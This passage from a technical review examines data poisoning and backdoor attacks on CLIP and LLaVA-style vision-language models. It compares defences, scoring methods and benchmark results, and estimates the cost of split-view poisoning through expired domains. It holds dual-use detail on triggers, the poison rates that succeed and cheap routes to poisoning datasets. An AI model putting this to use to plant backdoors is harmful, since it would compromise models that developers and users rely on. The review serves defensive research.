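SafeCLIP, from the same research group, tries to keep poisoned pairs away from the CLIP loss. It first trains on images and captions separately for five epochs, then runs one epoch of ordinary CLIP training at a very low learning rate. After that, the image and caption in a true pair should be more similar than those in a false one. The method fits two bell curves to the similarities and puts a pair in a "safe" set if it has a probability above 90% of belonging to the curve with the higher average. It applies the CLIP loss only to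 safe pairs and continues to train on the images and captions of the other pairs separately. The safe set grows by 1% of the data after each epoch.

In a test on 1 million pairs, 0.05% of them poisoned, the first safe set held 11.4% of the data. The paper gives the safe set's poison rate as 0.000375%. That would be less than half a pair as a share of the safe set, so it is probably a share of the whole dataset, which would mean the safe set contained about four of the 500 poisoned pairs. Across four datasets and five attacks, the final ASR was between 0% and 5%. The model trained on CC3M had an ImageNet accuracy of 18.2%, compared with 19.4% for ordinary CLIP.

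The same paper reports an accuracy of only 5.8% for RoCLIP. But the RoCLIP model was trained for 24 epochs, compared with 48 for the other two models, and used the caption pool every second epoch instead of every third. These settings probably account for some of the lost accuracy.

OTCCLIP, the 2025 method of Zhang and colleagues, also gives images new captions, but it compares parts of the picture with individual words. To do this it uses optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest match between two sets. If $C_{uv}$ is the dissimilarity between image region $u$ and word $v$, and $T_{uv}$ is how much of the region the method assigns to the word, the cost of a caption is

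$$
M = \min_{T}\sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\,C_{uv} + \lambda H(T).
$$

This example omits the last term, which makes the calculation faster. A picture might have two regions, a dog and a beach, each with a weight of one half. If the correct matches for the words "dog" and "beach" have dissimilarities of 0.2 and 0.3, the cost is 0.25. If every dissimilarity for "banana" and "peel" is about 0.9, the cost is also about 0.9. The method picks the caption with the lowest cost.

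Zhang and colleagues write that OTCCLIP has an ASR of 0% on all datasets. Their results show 0% in most tests, but 6.25%, or one image in 16, for targeted poisoning on COCO. When they replaced optimal transport with CLIP's ordinary similarity, targeted poisoning on 1 million CC3M pairs succeeded for two images out of 16 instead of none. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Their comparison of clean accuracy has another problem. All 20 accuracy figures for RoCLIP are identical to those in the original RoCLIP paper, where targeted poisoning succeeded 12.5% of the time. In the new tests, the ASR against RoCLIP was 56.25%. The accuracy and ASR figures therefore seem to come from different models, and such a table is only informative if both come from the same model.

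### What happens when other groups test a defence

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP have done much worse in some later tests than in the papers that introduced them. This table shows the ASR that remained:

| Tested by | Training pairs | Defence | Targeted | Patch | Blended | Warping | Patch, true captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, SafeCLIP | 1 million | RoCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
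| Yang and colleagues, SafeCLIP | 1 million | SafeCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 million | RoCLIP | 56.25% | 11.72% | 23.71% | 26.27% | 5.31% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 million | SafeCLIP | 6.25% | 0% | 5.47% | 3.43% | 0% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | RoCLIP | 100% | 0.1% | 51.4% | 13.4% | 0.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | SafeCLIP | 100% | 0.0% | 53.6% | 9.4% | 19.9% |

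All three groups found that SafeCLIP stops a plain patch. They disagree most about targeted poisoning and the blended trigger. The 100% for targeted poisoning is based on a single image, so it shows that the attack can get through both defences but not how often.

A higher poison rate can't explain the high figures for the blended trigger in the last two rows, because Huang and colleagues poisoned only 0.1% of the pairs with that trigger, compared with 0.15% in the SafeCLIP paper. They also used a different blended picture and worded their captions like the test prompts, and either difference could have contributed. The poison rate that Zhang and colleagues used is unclear, so a stronger attack may account for some of their results.

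Each of these papers also reports that its own method did best. Researchers know how to set up their own defence but often run older ones with default settings, so an independent test is stronger evidence than the results they report for their own methods.

### Finding poisoned pairs before training

SafeCLIP has to identify poison while the model is still learning. Huang and colleagues instead train a model on the suspect data, use it to find the poison, then discard that model and train a new one on the remaining data.

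Their method looks for outliers. In the poisoned model, triggered images lie close together and far from everything else. The method compares each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs. At a poison rate of 0.01%, such a batch contains an average of 0.2 poisoned pairs, so a triggered image has almost nothing near it. One of the scores they use, the simplified local outlier factor, is

$$
\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)},
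$$

where $d_k(q)$ is the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, $\text{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours, and $k$ is 16. If that distance is 0.9 for a triggered image and 0.6 for each of its neighbours, the score is 1.5. An ordinary image scores about 1. A related score, DAO, also adjusts for how the data spread out around each point.

At a poison rate of 10%, a batch would hold about 205 poisoned pairs, giving a triggered image many close neighbours. At this rate, DAO does little better than chance with $k = 16$ but works again with $k = 256$.

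#### AUC and recall

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when poisoned pairs are rare. If 0.01% of pairs are poisoned, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned pair higher than a random clean one. For example, if two poisoned pairs score 5 and 2, and three clean pairs score 1, 1.5 and 3, the poisoned pair scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUC is 83%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%.

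The AUC measures how well a detector ranks poisoned pairs above clean ones, so researchers can calculate it without deciding how many pairs to remove. Recall, the share of poisoned pairs that a filter removes, depends on that decision. A filter that deletes 5% of the data at random has a recall of about 5%, and one that deletes everything has a recall of 100%. Researchers therefore need to report recall alongside the share of clean data lost.

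A detector with a high AUC can still flag many clean pairs. For the patch on a ResNet-50, SLOF had an AUC of 99.86%, but to catch 95% of the poison, it would have to flag 0.25% of the clean pairs. In a dataset of 2.3 million, that is about 5,750 clean pairs for 218 poisoned ones, so 96% of the flagged pairs would be clean. For a patch with true captions, the AUC was only slightly lower, at 97.10%, but catching 95% of the poison would mean discarding 11.23% of the clean data, or about 258,000 pairs.

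Detection also depends on the encoder. With a vision transformer, DAO's AUC fell from 99.88% to 84.50% for the blended trigger and from 97.06% to 70.82% for a patch with true captions. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to filter the data, whatever model the developer trains afterwards. The search takes 15 minutes on four processors, not counting the roughly 100 GPU-hours needed to train the first model.

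#### TraceGuard

Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard as a filter that doesn't need a poisoned model. It uses OpenAI's public CLIP encoders, which the defender has to trust, and compares image-caption pairs across the whole dataset. For each pair, it finds the ten most similar images and checks whether their captions resemble the pair's caption. It then finds the ten most similar captions and checks whether their images resemble the pair's image. It also measures how often a phrase recurs and whether deleting it makes a caption fit the neighbouring images better.

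TraceGuard ranks all pairs by several combinations of these measurements and looks for those near the top of more than one ranking. It sets the amount to remove based on how sharply that group stands out from the rest.

The researchers tested it on 19 attack settings. Eight involve CLIP-style training or image search, nine involve models that write text, and two adapt attacks on image-only training.

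| Filter | Poison removed, average of 19 | Clean data removed, average of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC, which asks a vision-language model whether image and text agree | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CLIP similarity between image and text | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| Outlier detection | 7.4% | 3.8% |

The averages understate how well the simple similarity filter works against older attacks. In five of the eight CLIP-style and image-search settings, it removed between 94% and 100% of the poison while discarding about as much clean data as TraceGuard. It failed against attacks whose images and captions match, removing as little as 1% of the poison.

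The low figure for outlier detection is hard to reconcile with the results of Huang and colleagues. In the new test, outlier detection removed 4.80% of the poison and 4.95% of the clean data against a plain patch, about what random deletion would achieve. The test used 100,000 pairs instead of 2.3 million. The detector relies on a model that has learned the trigger well enough for triggered images to cluster, and training on so few pairs may not produce such a model.

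TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the data in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of a clean dataset assembled from several sources. In the main comparison, it found every poisoned pair planted by the BadCLIP++ attack, but in a test that varied the poison rate, it missed the pairs at all four rates tested below 5%. Li and colleagues say they took poison rates from the original papers, which would mean 0.3% for BadCLIP++, so the two results appear to conflict. The conflict matters because realistic rates are far below 5%.

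### Why good detection can leave a working attack

Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained new models on the rest. For most attacks the ASR fell below 1%, with little change in clean accuracy. The exceptions were not the attacks that were hardest to detect:

| Attack | AUC | ASR before filtering | ASR after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.86% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
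| Patch, true captions | 97.06% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Photo filter | 99.62% | 78.7% | 9.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 98.76% | 74.7% | 15.0% |

The attack depends on the poisoned pairs that remain after filtering. At most about 115 of 2,300 remained for the photo-filter attack, and at least 80 of 1,610 for the patch attack with true captions. These counts may have been similar, but only the photo-filter attack still worked. Its remaining pairs may have been unusually effective, or the difference may come from chance, since each figure describes one model. When Huang and colleagues added a self-supervised loss to the second round of training, the two high figures fell to 0.3% and 0.2%.

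Huang and colleagues also measured how well SafeCLIP's sorting step separates poisoned from clean data. Its AUC was 83% for the patch, which SafeCLIP stopped, and 57% for the blended trigger, which it did not stop. But the AUC was also high, at 82%, for targeted poisoning, which succeeded anyway.

Recall measures the percentage of poisoned pairs that a filter removes, but an attack may need only a certain number of them to remain. If 500 of 100,000 pairs are poisoned, a filter with TraceGuard's average recall leaves eight. If 40,000 of 400 million are poisoned, it leaves 640. It is unclear whether 640 would be enough for an attack on the larger dataset, because researchers have not settled whether success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the data.

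ToxicTextCLIP gives the clearest example of a defence that has high recall but fails to protect the model. TraceGuard removed 91.33% of the attack's poisoned pairs, but the attack success rate (ASR) went from 93.1% to 94.0%. The recall figures for this attack are consistent with a total of 900 poisoned pairs, which would leave 78, or about 0.08% of the remaining data. That is eight times the poisoning rate of the best-known CLIP backdoor. In a separate check, removing only the pairs that TraceGuard had caught left the ASR at 79.0%, while removing all the poisoned pairs cut it to 1.55%.

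Recall can predict the ASR only loosely, as two other filters show. The similarity filter removed 93.67% of the ToxicTextCLIP poison and VDC removed 93.78%, a difference of one pair if the total was 900. Yet the ASR fell by 46 points with the similarity filter and didn't fall at all with VDC. Either it matters a great deal which pairs remain, or the ASR varies widely between training runs.

Li and colleagues observed such variation directly when they repeated some experiments with three random seeds. Without a defence, an attack on image search that uses an ordinary word as its trigger had an average ASR of 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, while BadCLIP++ averaged 88.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. This fits the earlier evidence from other kinds of model that attacks with intermediate success rates are the least stable.

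Their results for the plain patch are too noisy to rank defences. VDC lowered the ASR by 87.5 points, so the undefended ASR in that comparison must have been at least 87.5%. SafeCLIP raised the ASR by 75 points, so the undefended ASR in its comparison must have been 25% or less. Nearly all the differences are multiples of one-eighth or one-thirteenth, which suggests that each ASR came from about eight or 13 trials.

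Comparing a defence with other ways of removing data is more informative. On BadCLIP++, TraceGuard left an average ASR of 4.2%. Deleting the same number of pairs at random left 88.8%, so the reduction didn't come from having less data. Deleting only the poisoned pairs, and all of them, left 5.6%. The trigger therefore produces the attacker's answer about one time in 18 even in a model trained without any poison, so TraceGuard's 4.2% means that it removed the whole effect of the attack, not that it partly failed.

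After TraceGuard's filtering, the attack's score was 10% or less in 17 of the 19 settings. That count includes two attacks that had barely worked before filtering, with scores of 0.02% and 4.4%. Of the 17 attacks that started above 10%, TraceGuard brought 15 down to 10% or less.

### Claims by attackers and defenders

*BadCLIP++* reports that its attack kept an ASR above 99.90% under nineteen defences, with a loss of less than 0.8 points in clean accuracy. Li and colleagues tested the same attack and found that several defences nearly eliminated it. The two papers differ in almost every part of the set-up:

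| | *BadCLIP++* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The data and, in the full version, the training | The data only |
| Training data | 500,000 pairs, used to fine-tune OpenAI's CLIP | 100,000 pairs from CC3M |
| Clean accuracy before the defence | About 59%, on ImageNet | About 98%, on an easier test |
| ASR before the defence | 99.99% | 88.7%, average of three runs |
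| ASR after the defence | Above 99.90% under nineteen defences | Lower by 88.2 points with TraceGuard, 85.4 with RoCLIP, 64.4 with SafeCLIP and 4.0 with CleanCLIP |

CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes a finished model on clean data, removed most of a plain patch backdoor in 2023 but hardly affected BadCLIP++ in either the attackers' or the defenders' tests. This kind of defence therefore can't be assumed to work against attacks developed after it.

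BadCLIP++ and Li and colleagues disagree about defences that change training, probably because they assume different threat models. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP are only useful if the defender runs the training. An attacker who controls the training can leave them out, so the full version of BadCLIP++ tests what happens to people who download a model. The results of Li and colleagues apply to a developer who trains on poisoned data, and they are the better guide to the danger from poisoned web pages.

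The "nineteen defences" also do different things. Some in the paper's overview only judge whether a model contains a backdoor. They don't change the model, so an ASR "after" the defence means little unless the paper specifies what the user does with a flagged model. For methods that flag suspicious inputs, the paper likewise needs to specify what happens to those inputs. If the system rejects them, they should no longer count as successes for the attacker.

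*InverTune*, published in 2026, reports large reductions in ASR from its repair method. Li and colleagues describe the method as combining trigger inversion (reconstructing a likely trigger from the model) with fine-tuning of selected parts. They did not include it among the ten defences they compared with TraceGuard, and the overview in *BadCLIP++* doesn't list it. Neither paper therefore shows whether InverTune would remove a BadCLIP++ backdoor, and its results against other attacks can't establish whether it would.

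Researchers also need to test attacks adapted to the defence, because a good score against existing attacks is weak evidence that the defence will stop an attacker who knows it is in use. Li and colleagues found that some adapted attacks got past TraceGuard.

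## Do these measurements carry over to models that write text about images?

These measurements carry over only in part. Researchers still report an attack success rate (ASR), but they have to decide which sentences count as a success, and the same sentence can pass under one reasonable rule and fail under another. Poison rates for these models are often between 1% and 10%, far above the 0.01% common for CLIP, largely because the datasets are much smaller.

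LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that researchers still use in 2026, shows how such models work. A CLIP image encoder turns a picture into 576 vectors, one for each small square of the picture. A small network called the projector converts them into the kind of vectors a language model uses for words. The language model then writes an answer from these vectors and the user's question. Developers can download all the parts already trained and fine-tune the projector, sometimes along with the language model, on a few thousand examples of their own task. Most attack studies poison this step, which takes little computing time to repeat. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) needed about 20 minutes to train each poisoned model. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) still trains only LLaVA's projector in most experiments,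 on 6,000 images in some.

### Scoring free text

The simplest test checks whether the generated text contains the attacker's exact target text. *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the ASR from classification by counting each such output as a success.

This test ignores the rest of the output. On pictures from the Flickr8k dataset, a blended trigger had an ASR of 100% and the TrojVLM attack 97.9%. Lyu and colleagues also deleted the target text from each output and compared the remainder with captions written by people, using CIDEr, a score based on shared short word sequences. The blended attack scored 4.5 and TrojVLM 114.3, so the blended attack had destroyed the captions while TrojVLM had left them intact.

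Whether an attack counts as successful can also depend on where the phrase must appear. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts a success if the phrase appears anywhere in the output. One of the paper's poisoned models wrote "You have been hacked lol" and then described a motorcycle in front of a green door. That output counts as a success in the paper, but it would fail under the benchmark described below, which requires the output to end with the phrase when testing for inserted text.

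Searching for a fixed phrase doesn't work when the attacker wants a particular meaning rather than exact words. If the target is "a pig lying on the ground", the output "a hog asleep in the dirt" should probably count as a success. Lin and colleagues use a separate model to embed the output and the target caption, and count a success when the cosine similarity of the embeddings is at least 0.6. They chose this threshold because it best separated the outputs of their backdoored model from those of a clean one, so it may not suit other attacks.

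A similarity test also needs a clean model as a baseline. One of their triggers is a small picture pasted into the corner of the image, and the target is a description of that picture. On Flickr8k, this trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.00% on the backdoored model, but it also had 43.33% on a clean model, presumably because the clean model sometimes described the pasted picture anyway. A disguised version of the trigger had an ASR of 87.67% on the backdoored model and only 2.00% on the clean one. Poisoning therefore accounts for about 86 points of the disguised trigger's ASR and about 49 points of the plain picture's, although the plain picture's ASR is higher.

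A person or a judge model (a second model that answers a question about the output) can decide cases that these rules handle badly. Lin and colleagues define a human-judged ASR because an output can have a similar embedding to the target but a different meaning, or a similar meaning but a different embedding. *Shadowcast* (2024) lists evaluation instructions that limit the answer to yes or no, a format that would suit a judge model. People and judge models also make mistakes, so their judgments need the same clean-model baseline.

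### Five goals and five tests

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark from November 2025, compares 12 attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. It divides attackers' goals into five kinds, each with its own test:

| Goal | What the trigger should cause | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | A refusal to answer | The output matches a fixed refusal exactly |
| Malicious injection | A normal answer plus an added phrase | The output ends with the phrase |
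| Jailbreak | An answer to a harmful request | The output follows a template that opens with "Sure, here is" |
| Concept substitution | A car described as a banana | "Banana" appears in place of "car" |
| Perceptual hijack | A description of the Mona Lisa, whatever the picture shows | The output explicitly mentions the Mona Lisa |

These tests differ in strictness, so an average across the five would mean little. The jailbreak test also has a high baseline, since 35.6% of the original LLaVA's outputs counted as successful attacks before any poisoning. After fine-tuning with a patch trigger at a 1% poison rate, the figure was 32.3% with the patch and 26.1% without it. The trigger therefore added about six percentage points, but the ASR of 32.3% was still lower than the original model's score.

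Each trigger changes the user's text, the image, or both. At a 1% poison rate, the text triggers succeeded at least 97.6% of the time for four of the goals on both models. For concept substitution, they succeeded between 18% and 78% of the time.

A near-perfect score for a trigger that combines text and an image may measure only the effect of the text. In most of these attacks on LLaVA, the text half alone worked almost as well as the full trigger, while the image half alone succeeded less than 10% of the time. In one attack, the researchers added training examples that contained only one half of the trigger and kept the normal answer. For targeted refusal, this reduced the ASR of the text alone from 100% to 9.3%, while the full trigger still scored 98.8%.

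### Image triggers at 1% and 5%

*BackdoorVLM* usually mixes 200 poisoned examples with 20,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%. It also tests a rate of about 5%, using 1,000 poisoned examples with the same clean set. The higher rate made two image triggers that had done poorly on LLaVA much more effective. The table also includes a blended picture, which had already done well at 1%.

| Goal | Patch, 1% | Patch, 5% | Stripes, 1% | Stripes, 5% | Blended, 1% | Blended, 5% |
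|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| Malicious injection | 0.0% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| Jailbreak | 32.3% | 99.7% | 31.0% | 66.1% | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| Concept substitution | 17.1% | 71.7% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 70.2% | 77.8% |
| Perceptual hijack | 0.6% | 65.4% | 8.6% | 92.3% | 93.8% | 98.1% |

Four of the 15 success rates for image triggers at 5% are between 65% and 72%, although the benchmark describes them all as consistently high. Small differences are also unreliable. What appears to be the same patch attack at 5% scored six or seven points lower in a separate comparison of training methods than in this table, with 64.8% for concept substitution and 59.5% for perceptual hijack.

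The jump between 1% and 5% doesn't show that a patch needs a particular share of the data, because the number of times the model saw poisoned examples also rose, from 400 to 2,000 over two epochs of training. With up to five epochs at 1%, the patch began to work for some goals but remained unreliable for those that depend on what the picture shows.

ASR also depends on which parts of the model are trained. At 5%, the patch's ASR for perceptual hijack was 45.7% when only the language model was trainable and 98.4% when the whole model was trainable. ASR varied between models too. At 1%, the blended trigger's ASR for malicious injection was 29.9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 93.5% on LLaVA.

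### Poison rates in a test of a defence

Yang and colleagues used higher poisoning rates to test OrthoPurify, their method for removing backdoors from a finished model. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL on 3,000 examples and poisoned 10% by default. In six of 24 combinations of model, task and attack, the attack's success rate was too low, so they poisoned between 15% and 30% instead.

This suits a test of a defence, because such a test needs an attack that works. With the default 10%, a patch on LLaVA had an attack success rate of 99.41% in image captioning, and OrthoPurify reduced it to zero on 512 test pictures. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that result is only about 0.7%.

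The study doesn't show how little poison an attacker needs, because the lowest nonzero poison rate it tests is 10%, and the patch already succeeds almost every time at that rate. The minimum could be close to 300 examples or a small fraction of that. The threat model gives the attacker full control of the fine-tuning, so the attacker would be free to poison 30% of the data.

The poisoning rate an attack needs depends on the set-up. *BackdoorVLM* and Yang and colleagues both attacked LLaVA by blending a picture of Hello Kitty into training images. In *BackdoorVLM*, 200 poisoned examples, about 1%, were enough for an ASR above 93% on four of the five goals. Yang and colleagues used 900 examples, or 30%, to plant the trigger for a question-answering task. Their blend was half as strong, and they trained only the projector, whereas *BackdoorVLM* also trained the language model. Either difference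 could explain why they needed more poisoned examples.

### Why these rates don't belong in one ranking with CLIP's

Ranking attacks by poison rate would make the CLIP backdoor of 2021 look 1,000 times more efficient than the default attack in the OrthoPurify study. Yet both used 300 poisoned examples:

| Experiment | Training examples | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
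| Carlini and Terzis, CLIP | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | Untrained model |
| *BackdoorVLM*, usual setting | about 20,000 | 200 | 1% | Finished model |
| OrthoPurify study, default setting | 3,000 | 300 | 10% | Finished model |

Ranking them by count would also be unfair. Fine-tuning puts all the poison at the end of training, and an attacker controls generated text more directly than CLIP's classifications. The success tests also differ, since one requires the model to write a fixed sentence and the other requires it to choose one label from 1,000.

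The attackers also need different kinds of access. An attacker who poisons fine-tuning has to get examples into one particular dataset of a few thousand, or run the fine-tuning for the victim, rather than plant pairs on the web. Poisoning 10% of the data may be easy for a dishonest contractor but impossible for someone who controls a few web pages. *Shadowcast* (2024) tested between 10 and 200 poisoned examples out of 3,500, or 0.3% to 5.7%. This range is useful for comparing poison counts within one set-up, but it can't be converted into a rate for web data.

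### Would poison from pre-training survive?

To connect the two stages, researchers could poison the pre-training data of an image-to-text model, fine-tune the model on clean examples and then score what it writes. None of the image-to-text experiments described above does this. Such an experiment could follow the text-only study by Hu and colleagues, who measured the ASR after poisoned pre-training and again after each of three stages of clean training.

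*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) fills part of the gap. Its attack, BadVision, alters a trained image encoder, and the researchers score the captions written by models that use it, such as LLaVA. When Yang and colleagues tested BadVision on LLaVA without changing the projector or language model, its ASR was 96.88%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.73% on a clean model. A backdoor in the encoder alone can therefore control the text. But the attacker changes the encoder directly, so the result doesn't give a poison rate for web data.

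An ordinary CLIP backdoor might not carry over well to models that write text about images. Zero-shot classification uses a single embedding for the whole picture, while LLaVA's projector receives 576 vectors. Backdoors that succeed in zero-shot classification can also almost disappear under a linear probe, even though the probe uses the same encoder.

It is also unclear how much clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor in these models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, and Yang and colleagues both planted six backdoors in LLaVA-1.5 during fine-tuning for image captioning, then trained the models further on clean data. The two papers share two authors, but their results agree for only two of the attacks:

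| Attack | Yang and colleagues, ASR before and after | Liu and colleagues, ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.41% → 98.44% | 99.38% → 99.36% |
| TrojVLM | 100.00% → 96.09% | 93.46% → 93.46% |
| Blended | 97.85% → 93.16% | 95.42% → 0.00% |
| Warping | 98.63% → 96.29% | 92.36% → 0.00% |
| Faint pattern that varies by picture (ISSBA) | 98.44% → 83.59% | 97.24% → 1.82% |
| Patch with an inserted phrase (VLOOD) | 81.64% → 28.32% | 98.70% → 98.68% |

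The gaps are too large to come from the choice of test images. They more likely come from differences in how the groups planted the backdoors or ran the clean training. A test of poisoned pre-training would therefore need to vary the amount of clean fine-tuning and report the ASR for each amount, because a single figure could make the same backdoor look either permanent or harmless.

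## Could these poison rates be reached in a real web-scale dataset?

An attacker could reach these rates for images. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, the same share as in the best-known CLIP backdoor. It is less certain that the buyer could have planted a working backdoor, because the captions would have stayed the same and developers who filter their data after downloading it might discard the poisoned images.

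### Buying images that a dataset already lists

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the price of poisoning a web-scale dataset. LAION-400M, CC3M and most datasets like them are lists of web addresses with captions. The list stays fixed, but the image at an address can change after the maintainers list it and before somebody downloads it. Carlini and colleagues use the term split-view poisoning for attacks that exploit such changes. In the simplest version, the attacker buys an expired domain and then controls which images later downloaders receive from it.

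To measure the exposure, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as lapsed if all four lookups found no record of it. Then they checked which lapsed domains a registrar was offering for sale, and added up the images on them, starting with the cheapest per image. These are the results for five image-caption datasets:

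| Dataset | Released | Images on lapsed domains | Share that $1,000 could buy | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| CC12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 15,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en (the English part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |

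Older datasets tend to be more exposed. In three collections of face photographs from 2010 to 2015, between 3.7% and 6.5% of the images were on expired domains. But new datasets can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and when it was released, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

Huang and colleagues cite this work for a cost of $10, but the original figure is $60 a year at July 2023 prices. In the abstract, that figure applies to LAION-400M and COYO-700M. In the main text it applies to all the datasets, but in a chart caption the cost is only "often" that low, so it is safest to apply the figure to the two named datasets. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images, so $60 works out to roughly 0.15 cents per image.

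That price is for images regardless of their captions. An attacker who wants the model to answer "banana" needs addresses whose captions already mention bananas, and those cost more. In an experiment described below, Carlini and colleagues looked for 1,000 suitable captions for each of ten target classes and kept the total cost under $1,000, or at most ten cents per image. At that rate, 41,000 images would cost about $4,000, if the domains for sale included that many images with captions about one target. The paper doesn't price such an attack, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

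Split-view poisoning only affects people who download the dataset after the attacker buys its expired domains. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the image requests without serving any images. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and made few other requests. By this strict rule, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads during the study. CC3M had at least 29 such downloads a month, and LAION-400M had at least ten.

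The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out this attack, and found none. One domain in CC3M had a new owner and different images, but the new owner was showing advertisements. Nine months after LAION-400M was released, 183 million of its images, or 45%, no longer closely matched the originals. The researchers checked a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious. But a small attack would be easy to miss among so many ordinary changes.

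### A test on LAION-400M

Carlini and colleagues also measured targeted poisoning directly at the scale of 400 million pairs, by training a model on their own poisoned copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten ImageNet classes that appeared often enough in captions on cheap domains. For each class, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions mentioned the class with copies of one unrelated picture. They then trained one vision transformer for 32 epochs.

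The model gave the attacker's label to six of the ten pictures. With so few trials, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 26% to 88%. The same model contained a second attack, which tried to make an image generator's safety filter reject ten harmless pictures. The attack worked on nine of them (95% interval 55% to 99.7%).

Each target's 1,000 pairs were 0.00025% of the dataset, though the paper's appendix gives this figure with an extra zero. That is 2.5 times the rate at which three pairs in CC3M succeeded 40% of the time in 2021, so the result is about what one would expect if the rate matters. It is harder to explain if only the count matters. In the RoCLIP experiments, 50 pairs per picture were enough for 15 of 16 pictures in a dataset of 1 million, but here 1,000 pairs per picture failed for four of ten. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence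 that a larger dataset dilutes the poison, but it comes from a far larger dataset than the earlier evidence.

The experiment had no trigger, and Carlini and colleagues did not test a backdoor at this scale.

### Which safeguards have been adopted?

The main safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. Dataset maintainers publish a hash for each image, and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B published hashes. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged, an option to check hashes.

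Both steps are voluntary. The hashes for LAION-400M are an optional extra, and three large datasets were released without hashes after the first version of the paper. The paper doesn't report how many people turn the check on.

Many developers have a good reason not to enforce hash checks. The researchers compared the original CC3M files from 2018 with the files at the same URLs in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the rest had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A developer who enforced the check would lose two-thirds of the dataset. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design an image to match one.

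Researchers still download training images from live links. For *Filter Like You Test*, Shechter and Carmon (2025) could download only 119 million of the 128 million pairs in one collection. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports that 8.77 million of 12.8 million pairs were still available. These losses show how little control a dataset's maintainers have over its images, although not every dead link is on a domain that somebody could buy.

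Datasets built from Wikipedia have a different weakness, which matters more for language models than for CLIP. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and an attacker who can predict when an article will be copied can edit it just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, ignoring bans and limits on editing. They suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot until editors have had time to undo vandalism. They told Wikipedia about the problem but don't report that it made either change.

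### What ordinary curation might remove

Most experiments start from a finished dataset such as CC3M, add poison and train. Large developers start from raw web data and discard most of it:

- **Similarity filters** discard pairs whose image and caption an existing CLIP model scores as too dissimilar, as LAION's makers did. DataComp is a benchmark in which researchers filter the same pool of pairs and train with the same recipe. A standard filter there keeps the best-scoring 30%, and Shechter and Carmon note that most methods keep only 15% to 20%. *HyperCLIP* (2024) uses a selection that cuts a pool of 12.8 billion pairs to 1.2 billion.
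- **Duplicate removal** deletes repeated images, captions or pairs.
- **Balancing** limits how many pairs any one subject contributes. OpenAI took at most 20,000 pairs for each search term, according to Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. MetaCLIP, a later reconstruction of OpenAI's method, also balances its data.

Whether poison has to pass these steps depends on how it arrives. An attacker who publishes new web pages needs them to be collected and then to pass every step. *Nightshade* (2023), a paper on poisoning image generators, predicts that collectors would miss a large portion of the poison released online. In split-view poisoning, an attacker who buys a lapsed domain replaces an image that has already passed. The usual laboratory order, with poison added after curation, is therefore realistic for this attack unless the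 developer filters the images again after downloading them. That second filter would need new scores, because scores from the time of listing describe the old image.

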